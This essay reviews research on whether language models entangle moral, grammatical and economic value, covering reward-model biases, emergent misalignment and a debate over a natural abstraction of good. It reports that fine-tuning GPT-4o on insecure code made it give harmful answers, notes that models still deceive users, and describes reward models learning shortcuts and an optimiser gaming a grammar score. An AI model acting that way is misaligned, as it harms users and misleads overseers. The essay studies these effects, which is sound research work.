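People call a deed, a sentence and an investment "good" without meaning that all three are good in the same way. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models keep these kinds of value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Moral and grammatical quality therefore varied independently across the 68 sentences. People's separate ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

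A second set of 68 sentences described the same actions but added an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. The objects cost anything from a few dollars to thousands. The models rated the sentences for morality, grammar and economic value. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Model | Moral ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Economic ratings with price | Economic ratings with human moral ratings |
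|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

All four models judged morality almost exactly as people did, but in some of them moral judgment affected the other ratings. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's savings on clean water for villages. Bad grammar didn't lower the moral ratings.

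Cho and colleagues then examined the internal activity of three of the smaller models. They averaged each model's activity over 48 sentences about good deeds and over 48 about bad deeds, and used the difference as the direction that represents morality. The positions of 464 other moral scenarios along this direction matched human judgments reasonably well. When they reversed the activity of Qwen 2.5 7B along it, the model became worse at judging morality, as expected, but better at judging grammar, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Reversing its activity along the direction for grammar made it worse at judging grammar.

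So moral information was interfering with the other judgments. However, removing the moral direction didn't reliably correct this, so Cho and colleagues reversed it, and part of the improvement could come from a new bias cancelling the old one. The economic result is also harder to interpret because the models rated the whole sentence and no people did the same task. A model may have reasonably judged that funding clean water has more economic value than abandoning children, regardless of the watch.

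The large proprietary models were exceptions and kept the kinds of value apart in their ratings, although some smaller versions from the same companies did not. Qwen3 32B separated grammar from morality but somewhat confused morality with price. A model's size, measured in parameters, didn't predict the confusion, but models from the same family tended to be similar. The overlap also appeared in models trained only to predict text, before any training on how to behave. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of "good" in ordinary writing.

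### Reward models

Companies often adjust a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Its mistakes are informative because it is meant to capture human preferences directly.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten public reward models with a human ranking from a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. They had each model score about 7,500 of these items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. On average, a model put a pair of items in the same order as the human ranking about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and in the same order as another model about 78% of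 the time.

The visitors ranked the universe first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. Breathing came about 17th for the visitors and 321st for the models. Five models put unconditional love first, and one put a sports bra first. Sex and "Black people" ranked thousands of places lower for the models than for the visitors. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words often appear in offensive answers that raters reject, so a model learns to penalise the words themselves. If so, the model has learned a shortcut instead of the value the raters had in mind. But the visitors were volunteers who weren't representative of the public, and they answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), so some of the disagreement comes from how the comparison was made.

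The models didn't treat "best" and "worst" as opposites either. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well for both the best thing ever and the worst.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, while controlling for the source and amount of preference data. The reward models still differed in their values, and the differences traced back to the original language models. What a system learns to value from people's choices therefore depends partly on the concepts it had before it was trained on those choices.

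### A shared direction for bad behaviour

Some experiments suggest that language models have a general variable for good and bad conduct. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues later found that models given different kinds of harmful training changed along a similar internal direction. They could use a direction taken from one such model to suppress the bad behaviour in another.

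Cho and colleagues propose that harmful training spreads like this because different kinds of value are already close together in the model, though they have not yet tested the connection. If they are right, the general variable resembles the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant that organises emotion words in many languages. It would capture the four value-laden concepts rather crudely. A surgeon who operates for a patient's benefit without asking her does something good for her welfare but bad for her consent, and a single scale can't record both.

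### Many models, few witnesses

Ten language models that agree about fairness provide hardly more evidence than one model does about what a mind would conclude without human influence. The models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and people then train them further on human preferences. Counting their agreement as ten separate findings would be like counting ten newspapers that reprint the same agency report as ten sources.

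Images also depend on people more than they appear to. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from the height of a human head, and that file formats discard details people don't notice. People also choose what to photograph. This affects some concepts more than others. A screen hides a ball no matter who films it, so V-JEPA's success with hidden objects depends little on human interests. But a video of two children dividing a cake exists because an adult thought it worth filming, and adults have usually taught the children how to divide it.

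Ramidi and Scharp think the common structure in embeddings comes from human experience. People encounter mountains and trails together, so they write about and photograph them together. An intelligence from a very different environment might arrange its concepts differently.

For many practical purposes, though, it doesn't matter whether a model worked out a concept or copied it. A hospital that uses an AI system to check whether patients have agreed to treatment needs the system to have the human concept of consent, even if aliens would not share it. The models in the entanglement study matched human moral judgments of simple actions almost perfectly. If a system can do as well with consent, its model contains something that corresponds to what people care about, which is what solving the pointers problem requires. A copied concept is least reliable where people disagree, or where the situation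 is too new for them to have written about it.

### Agreement that fails under optimisation

A copied concept can also match ours in every ordinary case but differ in unusual ones. Image classifiers recognise apples about as well as people do, but a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. A person looking at the same image sees an apple with some faint noise.

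Kulveit thinks concepts may be convergent without being natural, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* illustrates this with an experiment by Stanislav Fort and a colleague. Fort and the colleague trained classifiers to look at each image at several resolutions and give consistent answers. The changes needed to fool these classifiers then made sense to people. Turning a cloud into a mountain, for example, meant adding a dark outline and reusing the white of the cloud as snow, and turning an elephant into a dinosaur meant making it green and adding spikes. Kulveit concludes that earlier classifiers' concept of a mountain agreed with ours on normal photographs but depended on how the network was built. The experiment illustrates this problem better than it solves it, because other researchers later broke the new classifiers with stronger attacks much more often than Fort had reported.

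Kulveit worries that strong optimisation could expose similar gaps in the concept of good, even without an attacker. The entanglement study gives a harmless example. A program that wrote sentences to maximise their grammar score from Qwen 2.5 7B could raise the score by correcting its verbs, but also by writing about charity.

### Is there a natural abstraction of good?

In *Dialogue*, an exchange with Gabriel Alfour, davidad makes the strongest claim about values in language models, that recent models have grasped a natural abstraction of good. He thinks this happened suddenly, sometime between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). He once believed that any mind far more capable than humans would also be morally better. Systems like AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go without learning anything about morality, persuaded him that capability and morality can be separated.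 He still thinks so, but now believes that the most efficient way to become generally capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent.

Alfour replied that no human or machine has yet found a natural abstraction of good. He thinks people's moral judgment works only close to everyday experience, and that a language model can more easily learn what people think is good than what is good. He also pointed out that models still deceive their users. Davidad agreed, and blamed the way companies train and instruct the models. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams.

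Davidad and Alfour also used mathematics to discuss what evidence would count. Davidad suggested that goodness might be like integration, a simple idea behind many techniques, most of which aliens would probably share. Alfour answered that, if so, people would have an agreed definition of morality and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad offered the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as partial solutions, and noted that mathematicians found the areas of simple shapes many centuries before they defined the integral. Alfour thought these rights had too many exceptions to show real understanding.

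Alfour named some developments that would change his mind, such as solutions to lasting disputes over abortion or prisons becoming common knowledge. Davidad predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032. But people could come to agree because they all consult similar AI systems, and Alfour said such agreement would not count.

Davidad and Alfour disagreed most about davidad's evidence. Davidad's confidence had returned partly through long conversations with language models, and he thought people with more than 1,000 hours of experience could judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour argued that people who spend that long with anything come to think like it, so their impressions can't be an independent check. He would give more weight to tests of how models behave in realistic moral situations. Davidad also cited emergent misalignment, arguing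 that a model that generalises from one kind of bad behaviour to many must have a broad moral concept, through which good behaviour could also spread.

The results on emergent misalignment support the view that models have a broad concept of good. The largest proprietary models also didn't confuse good deeds with good grammar, which fits davidad's account. But a model that had copied human moral thought very well would produce the same results. Davidad's claim that the concept is natural needs evidence from a system that had no human moral thought to copy.

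### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train artificial agents from scratch in a simulated world, without human text, videos or demonstrations. The agents would gather food, trade, form partnerships and sometimes harm one another, and each would be rewarded only for its own success. Researchers would then look inside the agents for a variable that tracks whether one agent got less than an equal share, or whether an owner had permitted another agent to take something. The variable would have to appear when the agent was only watching strangers, and differ from simpler ones such as the amount of food in view or the danger of a fight.

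No published study seems to have done this, although researchers have carried out most of its parts separately:

- **Finding human concepts in a system that never saw human data.** In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. They found that its internal activity encoded many ideas that human players use, such as the safety of the king. Whether a king is safe depends on what matters in chess, so even an evaluative concept can emerge without teaching when the rules give every player the same goal.
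- **Representing what others want.** In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict the movements of simple artificial agents. It came to group the agents by which object they preferred, and it could predict what an agent with a false belief would do. Preferences are part of welfare according to desire theories, but the network had no need to represent whether an agent's life was going well.
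- **Testing socially trained agents for other concepts.** In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes, then gave them five further tasks, including one on keeping count of objects that had gone out of sight. The agents learned three of the five faster than agents without that training. None of the tasks concerned how the agents treated each other.
- **Fairness and rules among agents.** In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues found that agents cooperated better if they disliked unequal rewards, but the researchers had built the dislike into the agents' goals. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents that learned to obey and enforce a ban on eating certain berries. The simulation marked offenders and rewarded those who punished them, so an agent could follow the ban without any idea of what was permitted.

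Ramidi and Scharp propose using simulated worlds to test whether models of images, sounds and text recover the same underlying facts. Researchers would know those facts because they had built the world. They would have the same advantage in studying fairness and consent, but they would also decide how strong each agent is, whether it can leave a bad partner and whether it can lie. Bargaining theory already predicts that if all the agents were equally strong and free to leave, many would come to expect half. Researchers would learn more if agents trained this way also distinguished a share that a stranger gave up willingly from an equal share that someone took by fraud.
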